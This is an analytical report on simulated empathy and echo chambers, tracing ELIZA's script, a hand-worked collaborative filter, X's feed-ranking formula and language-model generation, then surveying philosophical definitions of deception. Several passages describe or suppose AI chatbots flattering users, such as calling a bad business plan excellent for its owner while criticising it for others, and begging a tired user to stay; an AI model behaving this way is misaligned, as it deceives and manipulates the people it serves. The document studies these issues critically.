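# Simulated Empathy and Echo Chambers: What Simple Algorithms Can Do and What Advanced AI Systems Add

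## Simple programs and advanced systems: the terms of the comparison

Simulated empathy is computer output that reads as understanding or concern, however the program produces it. An echo chamber is a setting in which a person mostly meets views like their own, and other people or a machine reinforce them. Worry about simulated empathy goes back to 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that turned a typist's own words back into questions, and found that people confided in it. Worry about echo chambers developed along with the web. People now tend to associate both with artificial intelligence, such as chatbots that hold long conversations and trained systems that choose what appears in a social media feed. But ELIZA only matched keywords, and a recommender that only counts clicks can also narrow what a person sees.

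The hypothesis to be tested against the evidence is that simple programs can deceive people and enclose them in echo chambers, but do not devise the means of doing so. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's phrases, and an engineer decides that a click counts as a vote for more of the same. A more advanced system that learns from people's reactions may find a way to please them or keep them engaged that nobody wrote down. This hypothesis would be wrong if the effects of simple programs proved too weak to matter, or if advanced systems turned out to use only the tactics their makers put in.

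### Five steps of sophistication

A *classical algorithm*, or simple algorithm, is a program whose behaviour follows from rules or a fixed formula that people wrote, including simple counting over user data. (In quantum computing, the phrase means any algorithm for an ordinary computer, which would include today's chatbots.) An *advanced system* learns its behaviour from data or from reward. These two categories cover a wide variety of systems, so it helps to divide them into five ascending steps, the first two classical and the other three advanced.

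1. Fixed rules. ELIZA is the standard example. Its rules are the same for every user and stay the same however long anyone types.

2. Fixed formulas over user data. A news site that lists its most-read stories counts clicks and sorts. *Collaborative filtering*, which recommends to a user what people with similar past choices liked, can be almost as plain. Give each film the score Σ *s*(*v*) × *c*(*v*), summed over all other users *v*, where *s*(*v*) is the number of past choices that *v* shares with the user and *c*(*v*) is 1 if *v* chose the film and 0 if not. If Ann shares four past choices with Ben and one with Carla, a film that only Ben chose scores 4 for her and a film that only Carla chose scores 1. Her list changes with every click. The formula never does.

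3. Trained predictors. *Engagement ranking* orders content by the predicted chance that the user will click, reply, watch or share. Nobody writes the predicting formula out. Engineers pick a model with a great many adjustable numbers, and training shifts those numbers until the predictions match records of what users did. People still decide which reactions to predict and how heavily each one weighs in the ranking. Collaborative filtering moves up to this step when training fits the similarities between users instead of counting them.

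4. Systems trained on reward. A predictor learns from a record of what happened. A reward-trained system tries something, receives a number, and shifts towards whatever earns higher numbers, sometimes over a long series of moves. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, describe a recommender of this kind whose designers rewarded it for users' long-term satisfaction, in the hope of keeping recommendations varied. Reward, in other words, has no built-in direction; everything hangs on what the designers choose to measure.

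5. Language models that converse and act. A *large language model* is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to give replies people rate well. That further stage, *training on human feedback*, adjusts the model so that it produces more of the replies that people, or a model of their ratings, score highly. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support. *Companion apps*, chatbot services sold as a friend or partner, are the obvious example of this step for present purposes. Some language models also act as agents: they search, keep notes and send messages.

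Real products mix simple and advanced parts. A chatbot built on a language model may open with a greeting that an employee wrote, and a feed ranked by a trained model may follow a fixed rule against showing the same account twice in a row. This report applies the label "simple" or "advanced" to the part that produces the effect being discussed.

### What a listener can judge from the words

If someone types that their father has died and gets a warm reply, the warmth might reflect any of three kinds of empathy. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *cognitive empathy*, which is recognising and understanding another person's emotional state; *emotional empathy*, which is resonating with that state while keeping clear whose feeling it is; and *motivational empathy*, which is concern for the other person's welfare and a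 readiness to act on it.

From text alone, a bereaved person can judge only whether a reply recognizes their feelings, and can judge that only in part. They know what they feel, so they can check whether the reply describes it correctly. But they can't check the process that produced the reply, and a template that copies the word "sad" from their message will sometimes pass. A reply can also claim shared sorrow or real concern, but its wording can't establish whether the claim is true. Questionnaires reflect this limit. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports people's ratings of whether an author "seems" to detect the other person's emotional state, to have similar experiences, and to be motivated to engage. Apparent empathy is worth measuring, but these ratings don't show whether the author has any of these qualities.

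Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, go further and leave out inner resonance altogether. They reason that a scale for machine empathy should cover only what a user can see, which is what goes into the system and what comes out. Their seven dimensions include whether the reply shows a correct grasp of the user's feelings, suits the moment, and keeps up a thread from earlier in the conversation. This is convenient because the same scale then fits both a keyword program and a language model. *Tool or Companion?* (2026), by contrast, describes AI-generated empathy as simulated through learned linguistic patterns. That description is accurate for a language model but would leave out ELIZA, whose patterns a programmer wrote by hand.

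Rubin and colleagues think it matters a good deal that a machine can express empathy without feeling it. They argue that its statement that it shares a feeling is untrue, and that it gives up nothing by expressing concern and would do so for anyone, so the listener cannot take that concern as a sign that they are important to somebody. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that human empathy leads the listener to expect closeness and future commitment, and that empathy which demands little of the giver is weaker grounds for expecting either. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply to an earlier article with a similar argument that a person can also doubt whether any other human being feels with them, and that today's systems are a poor guide to what artificial empathy could become. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, treat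 the machine's expressions as simulation and ask how they make people feel.

The appeal to doubt about other minds is probably weaker than it first appears. A listener can judge a friend by much more than text, such as whether the friend visits, gives up an evening, or remembers months later. With a program, the listener has little besides the output. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) lists identity and nonverbal cues alongside verbal ones, so a name or a face may produce some of the effect that people credit to the sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can generate caring language while operating purely as a text predictor. Warm wording is therefore no evidence of an inner state, whichever of the five steps produced it.

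Some people credit a program with understanding or feeling because it answers in ordinary language, a tendency called the *ELIZA effect*. Whether the program has deceived them depends on what "deception" means, which philosophers dispute. *Deception in the effect sense* is regularly producing false beliefs in a way that serves the system's function or its operator. *Deception in the intent sense* is acting in order to make someone believe something one thinks is false. *Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement instead of informing it. It does not require falsehood, since a chatbot that begs a tired user to stay another hour may not have told them anything untrue.

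### The Daily Me, the echo chamber and the filter bubble

The vocabulary for discussing echo chambers began in writing that promoted personalised news. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, imagined a newspaper edited for one reader, who might pay more for ten well-chosen pages than for a hundred. He called it "The Daily Me", though the phrase may be older than the book. The passage, which is in Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet, also describes a "Daily Us" for Sunday afternoons, full of things the reader had not known to ask for. Negroponte pictured readers turning personalisation up and down with a knob, and even moving a slider from political left to right.

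Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago, saw the same device as a threat to democracy. In *Republic.com*, Sunstein (2001) asked what becomes of a republic whose citizens can filter out everything they do not wish to see. According to *Disease and Cure?*, a review of the book, he feared that people would use the Daily Me as an "echo chamber" for views they already held. But in *Democracy and the Internet*, Sunstein (2001) granted that people could now learn far more than before, and much faster. In a radio interview carried by WNYC Studios, he described people as narrowing themselves by using the internet to talk mostly with those who already agreed with them.

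Ten years later, search engines and social networks had taken over the filtering, personalising results without being asked. Eli Pariser, an activist and entrepreneur, coined "filter bubble" in his 2011 book of that name to describe the effect, "a unique universe of information for each of us".

A *filter bubble* is a narrowed range of content that results from automatic selection for one person. It need not contain any opinions, so a feed that has shrunk to sourdough and tomato plants is a filter bubble. An echo chamber needs views and their reinforcement, but it can form without software, for example when someone reads one newspaper and has one circle of friends. *Polarisation* is movement of attitudes towards extremes, or growing hostility between groups. It can result from an echo chamber but doesn't have to, since a group of moderates may echo one another for years and stay moderate.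 The Reuters Institute's literature review *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* divides polarisation further into disagreement about issues, dislike of the other side, and the sorting of news audiences by party.

Not all researchers use these distinctions. The Reuters Institute's review treats a filter bubble as one kind of echo chamber, produced mainly by ranking algorithms. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "echo chamber" for both, partly because Sunstein's later work included algorithms. Albert and colleagues attribute echo chambers to the user's own choices and filter bubbles to the recommender. Readers who compare findings across these works can easily mistake a finding about one phenomenon for a finding about the other.

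Even the term "filter bubble" covers several measurements. Albert and colleagues coded 40 empirical studies and found that researchers look for the bubble in what the system recommends, what users click or consume, or what users come to prefer. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, make much the same division and join the parts into a loop. What people engage with affects what the system shows them, which affects what they think, which affects what they engage with next. The recommender's design governs only the first link. The other two depend on human psychology and everything else in a person's life. A finding that a video site offers more partisan clips to an account that watches partisan clips therefore concerns only the first link, and people who cite it as proof of polarisation have assumed the other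 two.

### Effect, fit and source

Comparing ELIZA with a current chatbot, or a click counter with a trained feed, involves three separate questions. The first is about the *effect on the user*, meaning what the person comes to believe, feel or see that they otherwise would not. The second is about *fit*, meaning how much the output depends on who the user is. One test of fit is to swap the users and see how much the output changes. A most-read list stays exactly the same, a collaborative filter's output changes with the click history, and a language model with stored notes may change its subject, tone and jokes. The third question is about the *source of the tactic*, meaning whether a person wrote the method that produces the effect or it emerged from training.

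The three do not necessarily rise together as systems grow more sophisticated. A lonely person may confide in a script with almost no fit, because the effect depends on the person as well as the machine. A closely fitted feed may leave its reader's opinions unchanged if the reader scrolls past the politics or gets the news from the radio. Training can also produce a crude tactic, such as calling every business plan brilliant, which no engineer wrote and which is not fitted to any particular user. A person can also write a tactic that fits closely, such as a rule that inserts the name of the user's dead dog into a message asking them to renew a subscription.

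It is not always clear whether a tactic comes from a program or its author. A simple program might have ten consoling sentences, give a sentence a point each time a user replies to it, and show the highest-scoring sentence most often. After a month, the leader might be the one that makes people feel guilty for leaving. The formula made that selection without anyone deciding on it, and its author may not have foreseen it. But a person wrote the sentence, and anyone could have read all ten in advance. The simple program therefore selects tactics without devising them, whereas a language model trained on the same signal can write a new sentence. An inspector can find a written tactic by reading the program, but can usually find a learned one only by testing the system.

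### What each kind of evidence can show

The choice of method matters more than usual in this field. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 129 studies, report that research on who connects with whom online often supports the echo chamber hypothesis, while surveys and research on people's wider media exposure tend to challenge it. Program code shows what a system can do and who wrote the tactic, but contains no evidence about the user. Definitions can settle what would count as deception, but not whether it occurs. A mathematical model can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce an echo chamber, but not that real people meet them. Randomised experiments on people can establish cause for the people and period studied, though Stray and colleagues warn that an average may hide a large effect on a few. Training experiments can show that a tactic emerges without anyone writing it, but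 if the users are simulated, its effect on people remains unknown. Audits reveal what a live service shows, but they often use bots, which have more rigid habits than people and can overstate how much extreme material a person would meet. Logs record real behaviour, but on their own they cannot separate the user's choices from the algorithm's. The Reuters Institute's review points out that data from one platform also cannot establish an echo chamber, because someone with a fiercely partisan Twitter feed may also watch the BBC. Surveys can cover several platforms, but they rely on people's memory of their media use, which is poor. Case reports and interviews can document that something happened to someone and how it felt, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens and what caused it.

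## What the programs do, read from their code

ELIZA is small enough to follow by hand. Weizenbaum (1966) wrote in *ELIZA* that a program's "magic crumbles away" once someone explains its workings in plain language, and that few programs needed such an explanation more than his own. He separated the general scanning program from the *script*, a list of keywords with rules attached to each. Anyone could replace the script without changing the program, and by 1966 there were scripts in English, Welsh and German. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum printed the full two-page script in an appendix, so readers can trace the replies in his sample conversation back to the rules that produced them.

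### How ELIZA builds a reply

1. Keyword search. ELIZA reads the typed line from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50. Some keywords carry a rank, and the highest rank wins. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords, but "everybody" can outrank "I", and then the reply is "Who in particular are you thinking of". At a comma or full stop the program discards the rest of the line if it has already found a keyword, and discards what came before if it has not. It never answers more than one phrase.

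2. Pronoun swap. During the same pass "I" and "me" become "you", "my" becomes "your", and "you" becomes "I", whatever the context. "You don't argue with me" turns into "I don't argue with you".

3. Decomposition. Each keyword has a list of patterns, which the program tries in order. In the pattern (0 I 0 YOU), a zero stands for any number of words, including none. The pattern splits the swapped sentence into four pieces: an empty one, "I", "don't argue with", and "you".

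4. Reassembly. Each pattern has one or more templates. Here the template is (WHY DO YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where 3 means "insert the third piece", and out comes "Why do you think I don't argue with you". The program works through all of a pattern's templates before it repeats one.

5. Memory and stock replies. If the line contains no keyword, ELIZA usually prints a stock remark such as "Please go on". But it also keeps a queue. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a line, the program makes a second reply out of that line and stores it. Later, when a line has no keyword and an internal counter happens to be in the right state, it prints the oldest reply in the queue.

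The queue accounts for the most impressive moment in the published conversation, when ELIZA seems to connect two of the user's remarks as a therapist might. Near the end, the user types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that the user's boyfriend made them come here. Because "bullies" is not a keyword, ELIZA uses the first "my" phrase of the session, "my boyfriend made me come here". Any other word that isn't a keyword would have produced the same question at that point.

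### A template for sorrow

Earlier in the conversation the user types "He says I'm depressed much of the time", and ELIZA answers "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". The keyword is "I'm", which the swap turns into "you're". The rule for that word drops "He says", spells out "you're" as "you are", and hands "you are depressed much of the time" to the rules for the keyword "I". Among those rules is this pattern:

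(0 YOU ARE 0 (*SAD UNHAPPY DEPRESSED SICK) 0)

The inner bracket matches any one of the four words it lists. "Depressed" becomes the fifth piece, and the first template attached to the pattern is:

(I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE 5)

All of the sympathy is in the template, which Weizenbaum wrote in advance. The user supplies one word for the slot. The same list has three more templates, and ELIZA goes through all four in order before returning to the first. The user's next line, "It's true. I am unhappy", therefore gets the second template on the list, "Do you think coming here will help you not to be unhappy". A user who kept reporting misery in these words would be told that ELIZA was sorry the first time and again the fifth time.

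Working through the printed rules by hand gives the replies to other sentences. "I am not depressed" matches the same pattern, but the template ignores the fourth piece, which contains "not", so ELIZA replies that it is sorry to hear the user is depressed. "I am sick of parties" gets a reply saying it is sorry to hear the user is sick. "I am heartbroken" gets no sympathy because "heartbroken" isn't among the four words, and the reply is "Is it because you are heartbroken that you came to me". If a user types "My father has died", the first template in the rule for family members gives "Tell me more about your family", and the second would give "Who else in your family has died".

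The tactic is entirely a person's work, and its fit to what the user says depends on a single word. Weizenbaum did put some of his own psychology into the script. He ranked "everybody" above "I" because he thought that people who speak in universals usually have someone specific in mind, and he described the script as, loosely, a model of certain aspects of the world.

### Why the machine plays a therapist

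DOCTOR imitates a Rogerian, a follower of the psychologist Carl Rogers, whose method relies heavily on reflecting a client's words back. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can act as though they know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the reply has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. The same reply from a program acting as a ticket clerk would immediately reveal its lack of understanding.

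The therapist role therefore makes the program's ignorance look like technique, and the programmer doesn't have to store any facts about boats. Weizenbaum observed that speakers defend their sense of being understood by crediting the other party with background knowledge and insight, and that these attributions come entirely from the speaker. Shrager (2024) generalizes this point in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*. ELIZA had no machinery for assigning meaning, so users did all the interpreting. In Shrager's view, they interpreted ELIZA as people interpret each other in every conversation, without any abnormal lapse of reason.

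Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that one of ELIZA's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. He thought a really useful successor would have to show people where it had misunderstood them, so that they could correct it. He also wanted it to build a model of the person it was talking to. ELIZA discards everything the user types except the phrases in its queue.

### The original, running again

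For decades, almost everyone who talked to "ELIZA" was using a version other than Weizenbaum's. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research company BBN, wrote a close copy in Lisp that spread through universities over the early computer network ARPANET, and a short BASIC version reached home computers in 1977. The original code was missing until 2021, when Jeff Shrager and the archivist Myles Crowley found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers at MIT. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe how they got it working on 21 December 2024, on an emulated IBM 7094 with a restored version of MIT's time-sharing system. ELIZA and its supporting code come to about 2,600 lines, most of them without comments. The team had to write a few missing functions and traced one crash to a single wrong character. They estimate that 96 per cent of the running code matches the printout exactly.

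The printout is a slightly different version of ELIZA from the one in the paper. It lacks the step that rewrites "you're" as "you are" and passes the result on, and it cannot fall back from one keyword to the next. When the team typed "He says I'm depressed much of the time", the program printed gibberish. It expressed sorrow only after they changed "I'm" to "I am". The session then followed the published one almost to the end, with one other failure at "You are like my father in some ways". This version also crashes if a user types a number.

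The restoration shows that users can change ELIZA's rules during use, contrary to a common assumption. Typing a plus sign starts a teaching mode, which Weizenbaum's paper barely mentions, where the user can add or replace rules. Lane and colleagues demonstrate this with one command that replaces the template "Why are you concerned over my 3" with the ruder "Worry about your own 3". After that, a user who complained "your spoon is too big" eventually got the reply "Worry about your own spoon is too big". The rules change only when a person types such a command, never through ordinary chat.

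### A recommender worked by hand

A simple recommender does change its output with every click, and its code is easier to read than ELIZA's. Consider an example with four invented users. Items L1 and L2 come from one side of a political argument, and R1 and R2 come from the other. Ben has liked L1 and L2, Cara has liked R1 and R2, and Dan has liked L2 and R1. Ana is new and has liked only L1.

The program scores items with the collaborative-filtering formula given earlier, counting likes as choices. At first Ana shares one like with Ben and none with Cara or Dan, so L2 scores 1, all from Ben, and the other side's items score 0. The program offers her L2. If she likes it, she shares a like with Dan, and Dan's like of R1 begins to count toward R1's score.

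| Ana has liked | Score of L2 | Score of R1 | Score of R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L1, L2 | already liked | 1 | 0 |
| L1, L2, R1 | already liked | already liked | 1 |
| L1, L2, with Dan removed | already liked | 0 | 0 |

With Dan present, Ana can gradually reach everything Cara likes. Without him, items from the other side never score above zero for her, however long she uses the site, unless she finds one herself or another user with mixed tastes joins. The formula is the same in both cases and doesn't refer to politics. The labels L and R are only for the reader, and the program would run the same way if the items were about baking and gardening.

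Dan's presence may not be enough to get R1 shown to Ana on a busier site. If ten more users have liked L1, L2 and a new item, L3, Ana shares two likes with each of them once she has liked L1 and L2. L3 then scores 20, while R1 still scores 1. If the page has room for only one recommendation, she gets L3. A site with hundreds of such items could keep R1 off her page for months. Working out what happens over many rounds of recommendations takes a mathematical model.

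An engineer wrote the rule that shared likes count as evidence of shared taste, but no one wrote a rule to keep Ana among the L items. If she stays among them, it is because the program applied the written rule to a particular set of users. Someone with only the code could not have predicted this, but someone who also had the table of likes could have worked it out by hand.

### Where X's engineers stop and the training begins

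A trained ranker can't be worked through by hand. X, formerly Twitter, offers the best public view of one, since it has released parts of its recommendation code several times. *The algorithm*, the guide to the repository it opened in 2023, lists a model that predicts whether a user will open and engage with a notification. The main feed relied on a similar "heavy ranker", which scored posts by the reactions they were likely to get. The code came without data or many of its key parameters, but it included a note on how much each reaction counted. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, repeats the first interpretation of that note: a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered as 75. This wording is a little misleading, because the weights, as Social Media Today lists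 them, apply to probabilities, such as the probability that a given user will reply and the author will then engage.

In January 2026 X published a rebuilt system. In 2023, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, engineers still defined hundreds of features by hand, such as whether a post had an image or how many followers its author had. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes X's documentation as saying the company had now eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Instead, a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, works from the user's history of likes, replies and shares. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that researchers were unimpressed with the release, and heise online pointed out that the ranking weights were missing. X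 supplied them on 13 August, according to Antipov's Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

The ranking formula itself is short. In the documentation, X describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted reactions, or

score(user, post) = Σ *w*(*a*) × *P*(*a* | user, post),

summed over each possible action *a*. People set every weight *w*. Training produces every probability *P*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty actions. It gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and minus 234 for reporting the post. The blogger traced the code with the help of an AI system, so the finer details deserve some caution, although Antipov also has a copied link counting for 40 times as much as a like.

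Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the model predicts a 10 per cent chance that a user will like a photograph of a friend's garden and a 1 per cent chance that she will reply to it. The photograph scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.10. For a post insulting her football club, the model predicts a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 6 per cent chance of a reply, so the post scores 0.31, about three times as much, and ranks above the photograph. But if the model also predicts a 0.1 per cent chance that she will report the post, its score falls by 0.234 to about 0.08, and the photograph ranks first.

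Nobody wrote a line of code to look for insults to football clubs, like the one the program showed her. Someone did decide that replies should weigh ten times as much as likes, which partly makes up for replies being rarer, and anyone can read that decision in the code and criticise it. But the model arrived at its 6 per cent from records of what people did, and nobody can tell why from its learned numbers. It seems fairest to say that people set the goals and training produced the means. That puts a feed ranker, which can only choose among posts that people wrote, somewhere between the collaborative filter and a system that invents its own methods.

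Even the rebuilt system runs a good deal of hand-written code after the sum. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent, and so on down towards 25 per cent. Those figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × (½)^*k*, where *k* is the number of that author's posts already placed. Another rule multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and a later step moves near-duplicates apart. X's claim about hand-engineered features is consistent with these rules if "features" means the inputs to the predicting model, but training alone does not determine the feed.

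The penalty for repeated authors spreads the feed across more people, while the lower score for strangers' posts tilts it back towards those the user already follows. Which effect is larger for a given user depends on the predictions, which depend on data that X has not released. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* made a similar point about the 2023 code, that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. X also withheld the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports the company's reason, that spammers would exploit them.

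### A reply that nobody wrote

A person could search ELIZA's script for the word "sorry" and find the line about being sorry to hear it. If they deleted that line, ELIZA would never express that sympathy again. The same search through the code that runs a language model would probably find no such line.

That code carries out a repetitive procedure. It cuts the conversation so far into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these through many layers of arithmetic involving the model's learned numbers, of which a large model has billions. What comes out is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the whole calculation again. The probability of a complete reply of *n* tokens is the product of the separate steps:

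*P*(reply | conversation) = *P*(*t*₁ | conversation) × *P*(*t*₂ | conversation, *t*₁) × … × *P*(*t*ₙ | conversation, *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose a user types that their father died, and the reply so far is "I'm so sorry". The model might give "for" a probability of 0.6 and "to" a probability of 0.2 (both figures are invented). If the program picks "for", then "your" becomes very likely, and after it "loss". The program builds the whole condolence this way, one token at a time. A second run might produce a different sentence, perhaps one that mentions something the user wrote about their father an hour earlier. With different learned numbers, the same code might produce only recipes.

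Shrager argues that language models are in one respect closer to ELIZA than to the AI programs of the 1970s, which had explicit structures for representing meaning. On his account, a language model also has a script, but training distilled it from enormous amounts of text instead of an author composing it. He also wrote in April 2024 that such models lose track about as badly as ELIZA once a conversation changes direction, but that remark is now dated. The comparison is good as long as we remember the difference in authorship. Weizenbaum wrote every line of ELIZA's script, and it can be read in ten minutes. The language model's "script" is spread over billions of numbers, none of which means "be sorry when someone is bereaved". Many people wrote condolences that ended up in the training text, but none of them wrote the model's reply or the conditions under which it appears.

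People write some parts of a chatbot. The company can put an instruction to be warm and supportive in front of every conversation, and if that instruction produces the warmth, a person wrote the tactic, just as a person wrote ELIZA's template. Any warmth that comes from training on human feedback is in the learned numbers instead.

### The part of the story that is not in the listing

With access to the code, we can trace where a tactic came from fully for ELIZA and the small recommender, partly for X, and mostly by elimination for a language model. But nothing in DOCTOR's two pages would lead a reader to expect that some users would be, in Weizenbaum's words, "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He knew this from watching them. His remark about crumbling magic is also a fairly bold claim about people, since a person might know exactly how the template works and still feel a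 little better after reading its reply.

Weizenbaum saw that these questions called for experiments and sketched some in the same paper. He proposed telling some subjects that they were typing to a person and others that they were typing to a machine, and making the script steadily worse to find the point at which people stopped believing in it. According to Shrager, he drafted a longer outline of such studies but never carried them out.

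## Whether a program without beliefs can deceive

The experiments Weizenbaum sketched would have measured how many people mistook ELIZA for a human, and for how long. They would not have settled whether ELIZA deceived anyone, because that depends on what counts as deception. Researchers often leave the term undefined. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report that 39 per cent of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition.

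On the oldest view, only a being with intentions can deceive. Many biologists disagree, having watched fireflies do it. Other people put the deception down to whoever built or runs the program, or to the user who reads feeling into it. Four cases help to show where these views part:

- ELIZA prints "I am sorry to hear you are depressed", and the user believes that something at the other end is sorry.
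- A program praises half the essays typed into it, choosing them by a random number, and a student believes that her poor essay is good. (Psychologists have used random praise to study flattery.)
- A recommender counts clicks and shows more of the same, and the reader believes that the page is a fair sample of public opinion.
- A chatbot trained for users' approval calls a bad business plan excellent, and its owner believes it.

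### No intention, no deception

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the philosopher James Edwin Mahon gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Mahon thinks the dictionary definition is too broad because it leaves out intention. Under that definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives people. So does Steffi, who truthfully announces a talk on Lewis, meaning David Lewis, to a friend who thinks of C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled her friend, but they reserve "deceive" for intentional cases. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, however, argued in 1977 that people can deceive without intending to.

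In other respects, deceiving requires less than lying, because it doesn't require a statement. A person can deceive by asking a question, wearing a police uniform or keeping quiet. So ELIZA's habit of replying with questions does not rule out deception. "Tell me more about your family" states nothing, but it may convince the user that somebody is interested. On the traditional definition, ELIZA does not deceive the user, because it has no intention to do so.

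Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people communicate by openly showing each other what they intend to get across. ELIZA cannot recognise such an intention, so Bonard concludes that it cannot communicate in this sense. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a chatbot's sentence still has its ordinary English meaning, whether or not the machine means anything by it, because the conventions of the language determine that meaning. If that holds for ELIZA too, its sentence "I am sorry" can be false even though nobody is lying.

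Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues gave the traditional view a formal shape in 2023. Their definition has three conditions. Write *B*(*x*, φ) for "*x* believes φ". A system *S* deceives a target *T* about a proposition φ if and only if

1. *S* intentionally brings about *B*(*T*, φ), so that the target believes φ;
2. ¬φ, meaning that φ is false;
3. ¬*B*(*S*, φ), meaning that the system does not itself believe φ.

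The third condition is looser than the traditional one because the deceiver need not believe that φ is false. It therefore covers an example in Mahon's survey in which Michael persuades Gertrude that an unsafe bridge is safe, though he has no idea whether it is. But anything without beliefs, such as a thermostat, also meets this condition, so whether a simple program can deceive depends on the requirement that it act "intentionally". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, has a stricter requirement, that the deceiver privately keep an accurate representation of how things are. The random praiser has no such representation because it never evaluates the essay.

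It is harder to say whether the trained chatbot can deceive, partly because philosophers disagree about what beliefs are. Functionalists hold that a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief, so a system that acts in every way as though a plan were bad believes that it is bad. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a similar view, but maintains that an agent with no beliefs can't really mislead. Suppose the chatbot criticises a plan when a neutral reader submits it and praises the same plan when its owner does. That would be some evidence of deceit, but it would not be conclusive, because a model's beliefs depend on context far more than a person's do. A researcher who changes the prompt may have changed the model's belief or merely set it playing a part. ELIZA doesn't raise this problem, because its script is open to read and explains its replies without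 any reference to beliefs.

In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) holds that a system must be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals in order to deceive, which requires less than a full human mind. Among systems that meet this requirement, deception varies along five dimensions, including skill and situational awareness. ELIZA does not meet it because the only goals involved were Weizenbaum's.

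### Deception among fireflies

Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception without needing to suppose that the female has thoughts about the male's mind. The philosopher Brian Skyrms published a definition to fit such cases in 2010. Fallis and Lewis summarise it in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*: a sender deceives a receiver if she sends him a signal that misleads him and she benefits from misleading him.

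Requiring a benefit rules out accidents, as requiring intention does in the traditional definition. If misleading the receiver benefits the sender, natural selection or learning keeps the signal in use, so the receiver's mistake is no coincidence. Similarly, a company can keep whichever greeting brings users back, and training can strengthen whichever reply earned a high rating, without the program wanting anything.

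Skyrms's idea of misleading doesn't require beliefs either. In his formal version, a signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises that of a false one, and it deceives if this happens systematically and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis accept the general idea but think the formal version is too broad, and one of their examples suggests why. Females of an imaginary species are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, with equal probability. An amphibious female signals "I am not aquatic". The male's probability for "terrestrial", which is false, rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so the signal is misleading under Skyrms's formula. The male takes her to the beach, where she gets a payoff of 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. Under the formula, she has deceived him. But her signal is true,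 and his probability for "amphibious", the right answer, has also risen to 1/2. A news page made up of true stories from one side could raise the same problem.

Random praise is a stranger case than it looks. Someone who knew that the program praises half of all essays, good or bad, would learn nothing from its praise. A student who assumes that it behaves like a teacher might expect praise for 90 per cent of good essays and 30 per cent of bad ones. If she began by giving her essay an even chance of being good, the praise raises her estimate to

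(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

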